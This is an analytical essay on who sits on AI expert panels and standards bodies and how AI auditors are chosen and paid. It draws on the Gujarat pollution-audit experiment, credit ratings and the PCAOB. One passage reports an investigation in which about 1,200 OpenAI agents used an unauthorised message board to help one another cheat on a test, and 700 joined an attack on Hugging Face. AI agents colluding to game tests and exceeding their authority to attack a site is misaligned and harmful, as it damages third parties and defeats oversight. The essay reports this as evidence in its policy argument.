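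The list of experts for the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel was meant to balance regions and the numbers of men and women. Germany and the United States each have two members, and Latvia, Senegal and Saint Kitts and Nevis are also represented. Mexico's delegate praised the list's "solid balance" of disciplines, regions and levels of technological development. Governments had different priorities for the panel. Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts to the Independent International Scientific Panel* records that China asked the panel to make capacity-building a core issue, Iran wanted developing countries to have a voice, and Britain stressed trust in the panel's rigour and independence.

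All 40 members serve in a personal capacity, meaning they speak for themselves, but they keep their jobs. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, writes that they come from universities, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations. A scientist employed by a company may give an honest opinion of its products, but readers need to know who the employer is.

Ukraine raised this problem on the day of the appointments. According to the United Nations account of the meeting, its delegate supported the panel but had "serious reservations" about the expert Russia had nominated. He said the nominee had close links with Russian institutions, including a role managing a leading state-owned bank. Ukraine abstained, and the Assembly appointed the nominee with the rest. The episode shows the weakness of leaving conflicts of interest to a political vote. Because Ukraine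 is at war with Russia, other delegations could discount its objection as partisan, and the Assembly had no neutral finding to compare it with.

In July 2026, Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel's preliminary report for omitting declarations of members' interests. They accept that the members are people of integrity but note that other international scientific bodies have procedures for such declarations. The European Medicines Agency puts its experts' disclosure forms in a searchable database. The World Health Organization discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports. Authors for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) disclose in confidence to a standing committee. Tucker and colleagues want the UN panel to follow the most open of these procedures and to add a conflict-of-interest committee, with rules on when a member must step aside.

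The critics also ask who controls the text of the panel's reports. Governments approve the IPCC's summary for policymakers line by line. It is unclear whether they will have similar control over the AI panel's reports, or whether the panel sets its own agenda. Its secretariat sits inside the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, which has its own policies to promote and helped screen the candidates. One of the critics, Virginia Dignum, served on the UN advisory body that recommended creating the panel, and she disclosed this at the end of the article. She and her colleagues are asking the panel's members to make similar disclosures.

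The European Commission chose the 60 members of its Scientific Panel itself, so the regulator appoints its own advisers without a vote by any parliament or assembly. Article 68 of the AI Act requires the Commission to select members with up-to-date expertise and to ensure fair gender and geographical representation. Members must be independent of AI providers and publicly declare their interests, and the AI Office must set up procedures for managing conflicts of interest. According to The Brussels Times, the members have experience in frontier AI, engineering, technical auditing, industry and AI's effects on society.

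These rules are stricter than anything the UN panel has published, and they should be, because the EU panel's warnings can lead to an investigation of a named company. But the Act sets no threshold for independence. The Commission must judge, for example, whether a professor is independent of a company that doesn't employ them but whose grants or donated computing time keep their laboratory running. The public declaration matters because it lets outsiders dispute that judgement. A strict reading of independence would exclude many of the people who know frontier models best.

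The Commission's power over appointments creates a different risk. A regulator that wanted to avoid conflict could choose experts who seldom raise alarms, while a zealous one could choose experts who raise them constantly. A rule about ties to companies would prevent neither. The panel's size reduces the risk a little, because 60 pliable experts are harder to find than six.

The EU has put its interest groups in a separate body, the Advisory Forum. Its members come from industry, including small firms and startups, and from academia and civil society. The EU's agencies for fundamental rights and cybersecurity and the European standards organisations have permanent seats. The Forum advises on standards and on practical problems with the AI Act. The arrangement resembles the ILO's separation of lawyers from delegates, except that the Forum has no vote and so cannot block anything.

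### California's seven-seat commission

California's law on auditors, SB 813, began in 2025 as a plan for the state's Attorney General to approve private organisations that would certify AI models. Certification would have protected developers from many lawsuits. Fathom, which sponsored the bill, told the legislature's analysts that it was one of only a handful of organisations likely to qualify, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Each organisation would have audited its own board and funding. Consumer lawyers, children's advocates and the state's Chamber of Commerce all opposed the plan, for different reasons.

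By June 2026, California's SB 813 had become a proposal for a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. Its seven members would have written the standards that auditors apply, the criteria for approving auditors and the procedures for suspending them. Five of the seven would have come from outside government, all appointed by the Governor. *SB 813* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, describes this draft and the amendments that the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, had accepted.

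| Seat | Who fills it in the June draft | Who fills it after the July amendments |
|---|---|---|
| AI business with more than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| AI business with fewer than 100 workers | Governor | Governor |
| Academic who has researched AI safety | Governor | Governor |
| Civil society | Governor | Speaker of the Assembly |
| Workers' interests | Governor | Senate Rules Committee |
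| Accountancy | President of the state accountancy board, or a designee | Practising accountant chosen by the Governor |
| Attorney General, or a designee | Automatic | Automatic |

Encode, an AI advocacy group, had asked for the change in appointing power so that no branch of government would dominate. Under the June draft, a governor could have appointed a majority sympathetic to business without appointing a majority of business people, because the Governor also chose the members representing workers and the public. The ILO addresses the same weakness by requiring governments to choose delegates in agreement with unions and employers' organisations. California's draft had no such rule, even after the amendments, so the Senate Rules Committee could have named anyone it thought represented workers, whether or not a union agreed.

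The change to the accountancy seat received less attention. The June draft gave it to the head of the board that regulates accountants. The amended version gave it to a practising accountant with experience of checking AI systems, whose profession could expect to sell the audits. Counting the two AI businesses, three of the seven seats would have gone to members with a commercial interest in how demanding the standards were. Practitioners know what an audit involves, which was a reason to include one, but the regulator would have had less reason to care what an audit costs or earns.

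The Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough to set AI standards for hospitals, banks, power grids and schools, because each field requires different expertise. It said established standards organisations bring together thousands of specialists over many years. The committee's analysts took the objection seriously and suggested more staff, or working groups that would draft standards and recommend them to the commission.

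Cost was a second problem. The Assembly Appropriations Committee estimated that the commission would need "tens of millions of dollars" a year for contracts with AI experts, a portal for submissions, office space and permanent staff. The committee still let the bill proceed on 13 August. Its *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists one substantive change, the removal of language that made the bill depend on other legislation, and does not mention removing the commission. By 26 August the bill no longer included the commission.

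The Senate's floor analysis says only that the Assembly's amendments "recast the responsibilities" of the state agency and the auditors. Cost is the most likely reason for the change, given the size of the estimate and the timing. A child-safety bill, AB 1709, may have been another. It was about to create an e-Safety Advisory Commission, and the June draft of SB 813 would have given the AI work to that commission if both bills passed. Governor Gavin Newsom signed AB 1709 on 10 September, as Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* reports. Without the August change, a body set up to protect children online might have written standards for every kind of AI.

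Dropping the commission may also have reduced opposition. TechNet, a technology trade association, had opposed the June draft, and the Chamber had opposed it unless amended. At the end of August, the floor analysis listed only the Business Software Alliance against the bill. Anthropic, whose models the approved auditors might assess, supported it.

The enacted law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, which already houses the state's technology department. The agency must convene working groups and report their findings to the legislature. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), these groups must include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors and AI safety experts", and nobody else is guaranteed a place. Workers' organisations and consumer groups are on a longer list of parties the agency is to consult "as appropriate". They went from having two votes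 in seven to being consulted in a process that the agency can largely shape. Companies lost their votes too, but their engineers will be in the working groups when drafting starts.

An agency advised by working groups is cheaper than the commission and probably more expert. Responsibility is also clearer, since voters can blame a governor's agency for a bad decision more easily than seven part-time members. But the commission would have included a worker representative and a consumer representative, who could have voted against its decisions. Working groups only give advice, which the agency can reject.

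The law also dropped the plan for the commission to develop standards, and only requires the agency to "identify and consider" existing ones. The content of California audits will therefore depend heavily on standards written by committees elsewhere. The arrangement may change again. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* reports that Newsom has since ordered faster implementation and convened an expert group to recommend stronger safety laws.

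### Standards committees and who can afford them

Most European AI standards come from Joint Technical Committee 21 of CEN and CENELEC. It works from a European Commission request that lists the subjects the AI Act needs covered, such as risk management and human oversight. Someone who wants to take part normally joins a committee of their national standards body, such as DIN in Germany or AFNOR in France. That body can then nominate them to a European working group, where experts write the standards.

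Once a working group has a draft, national bodies collect comments on it in their countries and vote on it, a stage called the enquiry. Companies and charities have no vote of their own. The experts revise the text in response to the comments, and a formal vote normally follows. A standard passes if at least 55 percent of the national bodies that vote are in favour and they represent at least 65 percent of the population of the countries voting.

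ISO and IEC work on AI through a joint subcommittee called SC 42. National bodies again nominate the experts and vote, but here each country has one vote, so a small state counts for as much as China or the United States. A draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members that vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against it. Before any ballot, the committees seek consensus, which under their rules does not require unanimity but does require that no important interest sustains opposition on a substantial point.

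Countries formally decide, but a great deal depends on who writes the first draft, because a national body voting at the end can approve or reject the text and propose changes but cannot easily start again. Drafting takes years of calls, comments and travel, and only their employers pay the experts for it. A large technology company can assign a full-time employee to the work. It can also take part through several countries, since its subsidiaries may join each national committee. A consumer group with ten staff has to decide whether one of them should spend two years on a document about data quality that few of its supporters will read.

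The EU partly compensates for this by funding organisations that represent consumers, workers, small businesses and environmental interests in standards work. These organisations can attend meetings and comment on drafts, but they cannot vote at European level. A grant for one or two representatives also lets them follow only some of the working groups when several meet at once.

In *Bias Baked In* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, found that 55 percent of the 143 members of Joint Technical Committee 21 worked for companies or consultancies. It concluded that the industry was writing its own rules.

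Counting companies and consultancies together probably overstates the presence of AI developers on standards committees, because a consultant may work for a technology giant, a hospital or nobody in particular. Companies that buy AI systems also count as industry, though their interests often conflict with those of developers. National bodies, rather than individual members, cast the votes. On the other hand, a list of members may understate companies' influence, because an engineer who drafts every week counts the same as an academic who attends twice a year. Measuring that influence would require knowing who proposed which clauses and which of them survived, and committees do not normally publish that information.

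Industry's presence is also easy to justify, because a standard for testing a model's resistance to attack is worthless if nobody can carry out the test, and company engineers are often the people who know whether it can be done. The California Chamber of Commerce praised the established committees with this in mind, and TechNet made a similar argument in 2025 when it urged the state to build on the work of ISO and its American member. Both groups may well be right about expertise, but they were also recommending the forum in which their own members are best able to take part.

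Unequal resources matter more when standards are written quickly. European AI standards fell behind schedule, and in October 2025 CEN and CENELEC adopted exceptional measures to finish them. Under these measures, a small group of already active experts could complete the most delayed drafts, and a standard could be published after a successful enquiry without the formal vote. Companies with no standard to follow have good reason to welcome this. But a small group drawn from the most active experts is likely to contain those with the most paid time for the work, and skipping the vote removes one of the points at which everyone else could object.

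### Whether members' ties change their votes

Conflict-of-interest rules are based on the assumption that members' ties affect their decisions. AI bodies are too new to test this, but US drug regulation offers evidence. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside specialists whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve. Each member's vote is public, and members disclose financial interests in the drug's maker and its competitors. The FDA usually follows their advice but does not have to.

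Genevieve Pham-Kanter's *Revisiting Financial Conflicts of Interest in FDA Advisory Committees* (2014) analysed 15,739 votes cast by 1,379 members at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. It used a statistical model to compare the odds of a vote in the sponsor's favour between members with financial ties and members with none.

Members with an interest only in the sponsor had odds of a favourable vote 1.49 times those of members without ties. If a member without ties votes yes half the time, a member with such an interest would do so about 60 percent of the time. Members who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone had odds 4.97 times as high, which implies a yes vote about 83 percent of the time on the same assumption. Members with ties to both the sponsor and its competitors had odds 1.16 times as high, a difference that chance could easily explain.

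The study suggests that loyalty to one company influences votes, but it does not support the broader claim that industry money buys them. Someone who advises five drug firms may have little reason to favour any of them, and may advise all five because everyone in the field wants that person's opinion. A rule barring anyone with any tie would exclude such people and might do little to reduce bias.

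The study cannot show that the ties caused the votes. Companies invite specialists who already think well of their products, and such specialists would have voted yes anyway. A vote for the sponsor may also be correct. The data cover only the ties that members disclosed, and only members whom the FDA allowed to take part. People with the most serious conflicts may not have taken part, in which case the study would understate the effect of ties in an unscreened committee.

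An earlier study, *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at Food and Drug Administration Drug Advisory Committee Meetings* (2006), suggests that conflicts of interest did limited practical damage. Peter Lurie and colleagues looked at 221 FDA meetings from 2001 to 2004. Removing the members with conflicts would have made most results somewhat less favourable to the drug under review, but would not have reversed the majority at any meeting. This is more reassuring for large committees with lopsided votes than for a committee of seven, in which one or two members often decide the result.

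The findings on drug committees are somewhat hard to apply to AI. California's requirement that working groups include engineers from competing companies fits the findings well, since rivals will notice if one company's engineer proposes a test that only that company's model can pass. But a drug committee judges one firm's product, while a standard applies to all the competitors at once. The competitors may all want the same level of strictness, in which case their rivalry would not protect anyone.

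Pham-Kanter could do her research only because the FDA published both the votes and the interests. The UN panel works towards an agreed text, and its preliminary report included neither individual positions nor declarations of interest, so outsiders could not detect a similar bias there if one existed.

### Members who think alike

A panel with no financial ties can still have less independent judgement than its size suggests. Suppose nine experts each estimate the probability that an AI model could help an amateur build a biological weapon. If their errors are unrelated, the overestimates and underestimates tend to cancel, and the average is much more accurate than a typical member's estimate. If all nine trained in the same laboratories and rely on the same three papers, they will tend to be wrong in the same direction, and averaging will not remove the error they share.

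Statisticians measure how far errors go together with a correlation, r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they are identical. Let each of n members have errors of the same typical size, with variance v, and let every pair of members have the same correlation r. The variance of their average is then v(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. For m fully independent members it would be v/m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent opinions that the panel is worth:

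m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Nine experts whose judgments have a correlation of 0.5 are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent experts.

| Members | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (California's draft commission) | 7 | 4.38 | 3.18 | 1.75 |
| 9 | 9 | 5.00 | 3.46 | 1.80 |
| 40 (UN panel) | 40 | 8.16 | 4.55 | 1.95 |
| 60 (EU panel) | 60 | 8.70 | 4.69 | 1.97 |

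As n grows, the result approaches but never exceeds 1/r. At r = 0.5, a panel of any size is worth at most two independent opinions, so going from nine members to 60 adds little. Drawing members from different schools of thought helps much more. If six of the nine belong to one school and three to another, errors still correlate at 0.5 within each school, and the two schools' errors are unrelated, the panel is worth 3.0 independent opinions instead of 1.8.

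The formula simplifies by assuming that members are equally skilled and all estimate the same quantity. Real panels also bring together people who know different things, and a labour law specialist adds knowledge to a group of computer scientists that no correlation measures. The formula does not imply that outsiders always help, because a member with independent but very large errors can make the average worse. The problem is shared error rather than agreement, since members can agree simply by all being right, as chemists do about the boiling point of water.

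For AI panels, r is hard to measure because many of the questions have no known answer yet, but there are some signs that it is above zero. One is that the evaluation profession is small and closely connected. Another comes from Tucker and colleagues, who note that the UN panel's report puts frontier AI and catastrophic risk first and covers the everyday harms and inequalities of existing systems in much less depth. They say this ordering mirrors the research agendas of some of the panel's most prominent members. The ordering may still be correct, but the report does not explain how the panel arrived at it. Critics who work on AI policy and social effects would also be expected to prefer a different one.

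Balancing a panel by region and sex reduces r only to the extent that its members have learned different things. Two researchers from different continents who took their doctorates in the same department may share more assumptions than two neighbours who work in different fields. Conflict-of-interest forms do not help, since they cover shares and salaries. California's law may raise r slightly because it reserves places for "AI safety experts". Some people use that phrase for anyone who studies harm from AI, while others reserve it for those who worry about losing control of AI, and the agency will have to decide which meaning applies.

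Kalkar and colleagues propose that the organisations that audit AI systems should not choose which risks call for regulation. A shared outlook among auditors could then distort a finding but not the choice of subjects. A scientific panel cannot use this remedy, because choosing subjects is a large part of its work, but it can let readers see its disagreements. The UN panel wrote in its report that "no member endorses every point" but did not disclose who doubted what, or how many did. Tucker and colleagues want the panel to publish its threshold for consensus and to set out competing views with the evidence for each.

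A panel could also ask its members for written estimates before they meet, so that the most senior member's opinion does not shape everyone else's. If the 40 estimates varied widely, readers would see that the experts are unsure. If they were similar, the panel would still have to work out whether the evidence was clear or the members had all read the same papers.

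## Who chooses and pays the auditor

The company under audit usually hires the auditor, pays it and decides whether to hire it again. The auditor also reaches its conclusion alone, whereas a committee member who favours one company still has to persuade the rest of the committee. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that the audited party directly hired its auditor in every audit market they knew of. They ran an experiment in India to see what happens when someone else does the hiring.

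### When a false report pays

An auditor that finds a serious failure can report it and risk losing the client, or report a pass and risk exposure. If only money mattered, it would tell the truth when

p × L > B

Here p is the chance that someone exposes a false report, and L is the auditor's loss if that happens, from fines, lost approval and lost clients. B is the business it would lose by reporting truthfully, including fees from other companies that would avoid an auditor known to be strict.

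Suppose a small firm audits an AI developer, and its future work for that developer is worth $1 million in today's money. A failing report would end the relationship, so B is $1 million. Exposure of a false report would put the firm, which is worth $5 million, out of business, so L is $5 million. If the chance of exposure is 5 percent, lying has an expected cost of $250,000 and saves $1 million. The firm gains by lying if the chance of exposure is below 20 percent.

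Heavier penalties would not help much here. With a 5 percent chance of exposure, L would have to exceed $20 million, and a firm worth $5 million cannot lose that much. More checking would work. So would having an outside body choose the auditor instead of the developer, because a failing report would then cost the audit firm almost nothing, and even a 5 percent chance of exposure would be enough to deter lying.

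The inequality leaves out professional pride, which keeps many auditors honest when lying would be profitable. It also leaves out self-deception. Max Bazerman and his co-authors, whose work Duflo and colleagues cite, suggest that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Such auditors never decide to lie, so the threat of exposure may affect them less than it affects deliberate cheats.

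### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required factories with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit of their emissions. The factory hires and pays an auditor, who visits in three seasons, measures pollutants in the air and water, and sends the results to the state's pollution regulator. The scheme had strong formal safeguards. Auditors needed recertification every two years, could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports, and could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row.

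Before the study began, the regulators, auditors and factories all agreed that the reports were unreliable. Factories reported paying an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a full audit of a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees. Many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements they reported.

Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They put about half, chosen at random, under new rules in 2009 and 2010 and left the rest under the old ones as a control group. The researchers randomly assigned an auditor to each treated plant, and the plant had to accept the assignment. A central pool paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a modest profit. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of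 the readings, typically about ten days after the auditor took them.

In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy. The half of the auditors whose readings best matched the re-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter received 40,000, and the least accurate quarter received 35,000. This kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the study, the researchers also re-checked some of the control plants and found that auditors under the old rules had falsely reported about 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit. The results for airborne dust were especially bad. Auditors reported 93 percent of control plants as compliant, but 59 percent of the re-check readings were over the limit. Auditors placed 73 percent of their dust readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit, but only 19 percent of the re-check readings fell in that range. They seem to have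 picked numbers that would pass without looking suspiciously good.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80 percent but did not disappear. Treated auditors still placed 39 percent of their dust readings just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the re-checks. In 2010, 15 of the 34 auditing firms worked under both sets of rules at once, and those firms reported more pollution at the treated plants than at the others. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. It also could not have come simply from auditors having more money, because a firm could have spent the extra income on any of its audits.

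About six months after the last audits, emissions at treated plants were on average 0.21 standard deviations lower than at control plants (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while air pollution showed no clear change. A few extremely dirty control plants account for part of the overall difference, which shrinks to 0.11 when the highest 1 percent of readings are capped.

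The share of readings within the legal limit barely moved, because the reductions came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator's two harshest responses were to issue a closure notice or cut off a plant's electricity. It used one of them in more than 70 percent of cases where a plant emitted over ten times the limit, but in under 10 percent of cases where a plant emitted less than one and a half times the limit. Honest audits changed the behaviour of factories that risked a serious penalty, but apparently not that of the others.

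The researchers applied the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately, so nobody can say how much of the fall in false reports came from random assignment and how much from the re-checks. The effects of the four changes on pollution cannot be separated at all, though there are a few clues about their separate effects on reporting.

| Change | What it did to the auditor's incentives | Evidence of its own effect on reporting |
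|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A plant could no longer drop a strict auditor or shop for a lenient one | None |
| Flat fee from a central pool | Pay covered the work and did not depend on the result | None |
| Re-checks of 20 percent of readings | False readings were more likely to come to light | Tentative: auditors who had recently had a re-check reported more accurately at control plants |
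| Accuracy pay in the second year | Readings that matched the re-checks earned more | Suggestive: reported pollution at treated plants jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations when it began, though without a randomised comparison |

Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. Without re-checks, an auditor could collect the higher fee and still make up the numbers, or take a side payment from the plant. If plants still chose their auditors, re-checks would give only weak incentives, because plants would keep hiring auditors known to be lenient. Accuracy pay probably wasn't enough on its own either, because the gap between the top and bottom rates was 17,500 rupees, less than the 26,000 rupees that the researchers estimate an auditor saved by not doing the work. Fear of losing future assignments presumably made up the difference.

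Gujarat already required factories to rotate auditors and could withdraw auditors' certificates, yet 29 percent of readings were false. The regulator assumed the reports were worthless and gave them only a cursory review, so an auditor's chance of being caught was close to zero and the size of the potential loss hardly mattered. The rotation rule did not help because a factory that had to change auditors could simply hire another lenient one.

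### Credit ratings before 2008

A similar conflict of interest had much larger consequences in finance. Before the 2008 crisis, banks bundled home loans into securities and paid credit rating agencies to grade them. The US government had formally designated the agencies, and many investors relied on their top grade, AAA, as a sign of safety. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that if an agency's analyst thought a bundle did not deserve an AAA, the bank took its business to a more accommodating competitor. When the housing market collapsed, the securities lost value and the agencies downgraded them.

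Scholl stresses that penalties would come a decade or so later, if at all, while an agency that refused AAA ratings would have lost its market share at once. Delay reduces the present value of L. In the earlier example, a loss of $5 million ten years from now is worth about $1.9 million today at an interest rate of 10 percent, so the firm would gain by lying unless the chance of exposure was above 52 percent, instead of the earlier 20 percent.

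Duflo and colleagues cite two studies that support this account, though neither was an experiment. Griffin and Tang (2011) compared two teams inside one credit rating agency and found that the team monitoring existing securities judged them more accurately than the team that dealt with new business. The gap between the two teams' judgments predicted later downgrades. Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

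In 2008, New York Attorney General Andrew Cuomo reached an agreement that required banks to pay credit rating agencies upfront. An agency would then earn something even if the bank disliked its opinion, but the bank still chose which agency would rate its next deal.

Rating agencies had one advantage over AI auditors in that many investors wanted accurate ratings. Scholl doubts that the customers of AI companies will always want strict audits. Someone who buys a building wants a thorough fire inspection because a fire could destroy the building and kill them. A company that buys an AI system may prefer fewer restrictions and more features, since much of the harm from a serious failure would fall on other people.

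### How AI evaluators are paid now

In a voluntary accord with the White House in September 2026, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). Funding remained unsettled. "To a degree, the problem, as always, is money," Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026).

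Auditors can avoid depending on a company's fees by working unpaid. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though the companies give it access to their models and free use of them, according to METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*. In August 2026 METR and Redwood Research published an investigation of how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI, according to Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Their findings were unflattering. About 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help one another cheat on a test, and 700 of them joined the attack.

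OpenAI could limit what the investigators examined. Its agreement with them covered the agents' behaviour, reasoning and collaboration, but excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the company's own investigation. Even an evaluator that works for free can lose its access, so B in the inequality is still above zero.

Auditors who do not charge for their work still need donors. Tech Policy Press describes philanthropic money for evaluation as unpredictable and insufficient. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits, has raised $7.5 million, partly from employees of leading AI companies, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. AVERI's founder, Miles Brundage, says these donors want more accountability.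 That is plausible, since people seldom fund scrutiny of their employer in order to protect it. However, donors who own shares in one company might prefer that its rivals be examined first.

Other evaluators charge for their work. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* provides for payment at fair market value, never dependent on the outcome, and rules out other grants or investments from organisations that Apollo evaluates. Apollo began as a non-profit and in 2026 became a public benefit corporation, which may earn profits for its owners while pursuing a stated public purpose.

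California has written a similar principle into law. Under SB 813, an IVO may accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make the payment or its size depend on the results. The state must also consider whether the IVO's operations and management are independent of the company, and each IVO must report every year on changes in its funding sources that bear on its independence.

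This forbids a company from paying only for a pass, a condition that Gujarat's factories could attach to an auditor's fee. But an auditor can still receive its full fee for a failing report and never be hired by that client again. Hiring an IVO is optional, so a developer can also respond to a strict one by going without. Payment at "market rates" may not be enough either, since the market rate in Gujarat was too low to pay for the measurements. An auditor with twenty clients can afford to lose one, so California's agency could reduce the problem by asking applicants what share of their income comes from each client.

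All of these arrangements need, at a minimum, to disclose who pays, and in one well-known case that disclosure came late. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI released FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems for testing AI. OpenAI had paid for it and had access to much of it, but a contract kept Epoch from revealing OpenAI's support until the company announced a record score with its o3 model, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems did not know of OpenAI's support. Epoch had kept some problems back for independent testing and had a verbal promise that OpenAI would not train on the rest. Its lead mathematician said he believed the score was accurate, but that Epoch could not vouch for it until it had run its own test.

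### Shares, consulting and the right to pick the team

Even when the auditing organisation's fee creates no conflict of interest, its employees may have a stake in the result. Stosz and colleagues (2025), whose guidance Kalkar and colleagues endorse, propose that evaluators should not assess a company if they or an immediate family member directly hold its shares. The rule matters more in AI than in most fields, because many qualified testers used to work for the developers and took part of their pay in shares. Tech Policy Press notes that they usually cannot sell these shares until some time has passed, so former employees may be unable to end the conflict even if they want to.

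Recusal deals with individuals, but the larger conflicts often belong to the organisation. A firm that depends on one developer for half its income has the same reason to please that developer whoever is on the team. Recusal also doesn't cover hopes of a future job at the developer or of a takeover. OpenAI considered buying Goodfire, one of the evaluators it engaged in November 2026, for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire declined, according to a report in The Information cited in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible sale at that price would still outweigh any assessment fee, and no recusal rule for shareholders would cover it.

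In September 2026 Anthropic announced a partnership with Accenture, a large global consultancy, to create a full-service evaluation practice. A single evaluation contract is a tiny part of Accenture's revenue, and the firm has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients, so it has reason to report honestly even at the risk of losing the contract. But consultancies also earn money by helping companies adopt new technology. If a consultancy sells services built around a developer's models, reporting that the models are unsafe could cost it that business, which could be worth far more than the evaluation fee.

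Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its books, and overlooked signs of fraud. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 then barred auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues want the same rule for AI, so that an independent verification organization (IVO) could not sell a company advice on fixing the problems it had found. Andersen's clients left after Enron, which shows that an auditor can lose its whole business over a failed audit. Scholl doubts that this would happen again, because so few big accounting firms are left that governments are reluctant to let another one fail. By contrast, the accountants of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that collapsed in 2022, paid a fine of $745,000.

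OpenAI's contracts of November 2026 show how much control a developer has when it chooses its own assessors. It signed separate agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo has a team of six inside the company for four months, while Transluce's first assessment lasts six weeks. METR will examine misbehaviour in one large training run, which OpenAI acknowledges is narrower than METR had proposed. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that in many cases OpenAI can approve the members of the evaluation team and choose which employees they may speak to. The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, which is a reason to read the headline with care. But thezvi, who welcomed the agreements as a first step, also judged that they fall well short of the employee-like access OpenAI's chief executive had promised.

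Some of these limits are ordinary security, since a company with secrets has to know who is in the building. They become a problem when the company negotiating them could also have chosen a different auditor. Mikita Balesni, a safety researcher recently dismissed by OpenAI, said that outside auditors were bargaining with the company over small improvements in access and scope. An auditor assigned by a third party, with access terms fixed in advance, would not have had to bargain.

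### Fees that companies must pay but cannot direct

The most thorough proposals make companies pay for audits without letting them choose the auditor. They usually start from the PCAOB, the US inspector of company auditors, which has a secure income that the firms it inspects do not control. Each year the board draws up a budget, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the federal regulator of the stock market, must approve the budget and the fees. The board then charges listed companies and securities dealers an "accounting support fee". A listed company's share depends on its market value:

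company's fee = total fee × (company's market value ÷ market value of all paying companies)

If the board needed $300 million from listed companies, a company that made up 1 percent of their combined value would owe $3 million. The smallest companies pay nothing. The fee is compulsory, and an auditing firm may not sign a clean opinion on the accounts of a client whose payment is overdue. A company therefore cannot punish the board by withholding money, and it pays the same whether the board has been lenient or harsh with its auditor.

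This money pays for inspections of auditors, not for the auditors themselves. Each listed company still selects and pays its own auditing firm, although the law gives the choice to a committee of independent directors instead of the executives. In 2002, three former heads of the Securities and Exchange Commission testified to Congress in favour of forcing companies to change auditors regularly, but Congress declined to require it. In the inequality, the PCAOB raises p and L but leaves B mostly unchanged. The proposals for AI would collect money the same way but use it to pay the auditors, which accounting has never tried.

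Kalkar and colleagues would give the job of choosing and paying auditors to a fund administrator, which would sit within the body that approves auditors but have its own governance. Companies would pay in advance, with higher fees for systems that are more complex to assess. Approved auditors would submit a plan for each audit, and a committee whose members serve fixed terms would compare the plans on technical quality, security and staffing before looking at price. If several auditors qualified, the committee could rotate the work among them. A developer could object to an assigned auditor by documenting a conflict of interest or a missing qualification, but could not pick a replacement.

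The administrator would pay the auditor as it finished each agreed stage, and would not pay more for a favourable result or for finding extra faults. The administrator would not see the findings, so they could not influence whom it hired next. Part of the fund would go into a reserve for repeat audits, which neither the companies nor the original auditor could block. These repeat audits would serve the same purpose as the re-checks in Gujarat.

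The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a similar structure. A federal clearinghouse would accredit auditors, collect fees from the industry and assign audits as a neutral intermediary. The main difference is that companies would opt in. This is easier to get through Congress, but a company that expected a bad audit could stay out, or leave after one. Even in Gujarat, where audits were compulsory, about three in ten plants filed no report in a given year, and Duflo and colleagues found signs that especially dirty plants were among them. An opt-in scheme would need a strong reward for joining, such as access to government contracts.

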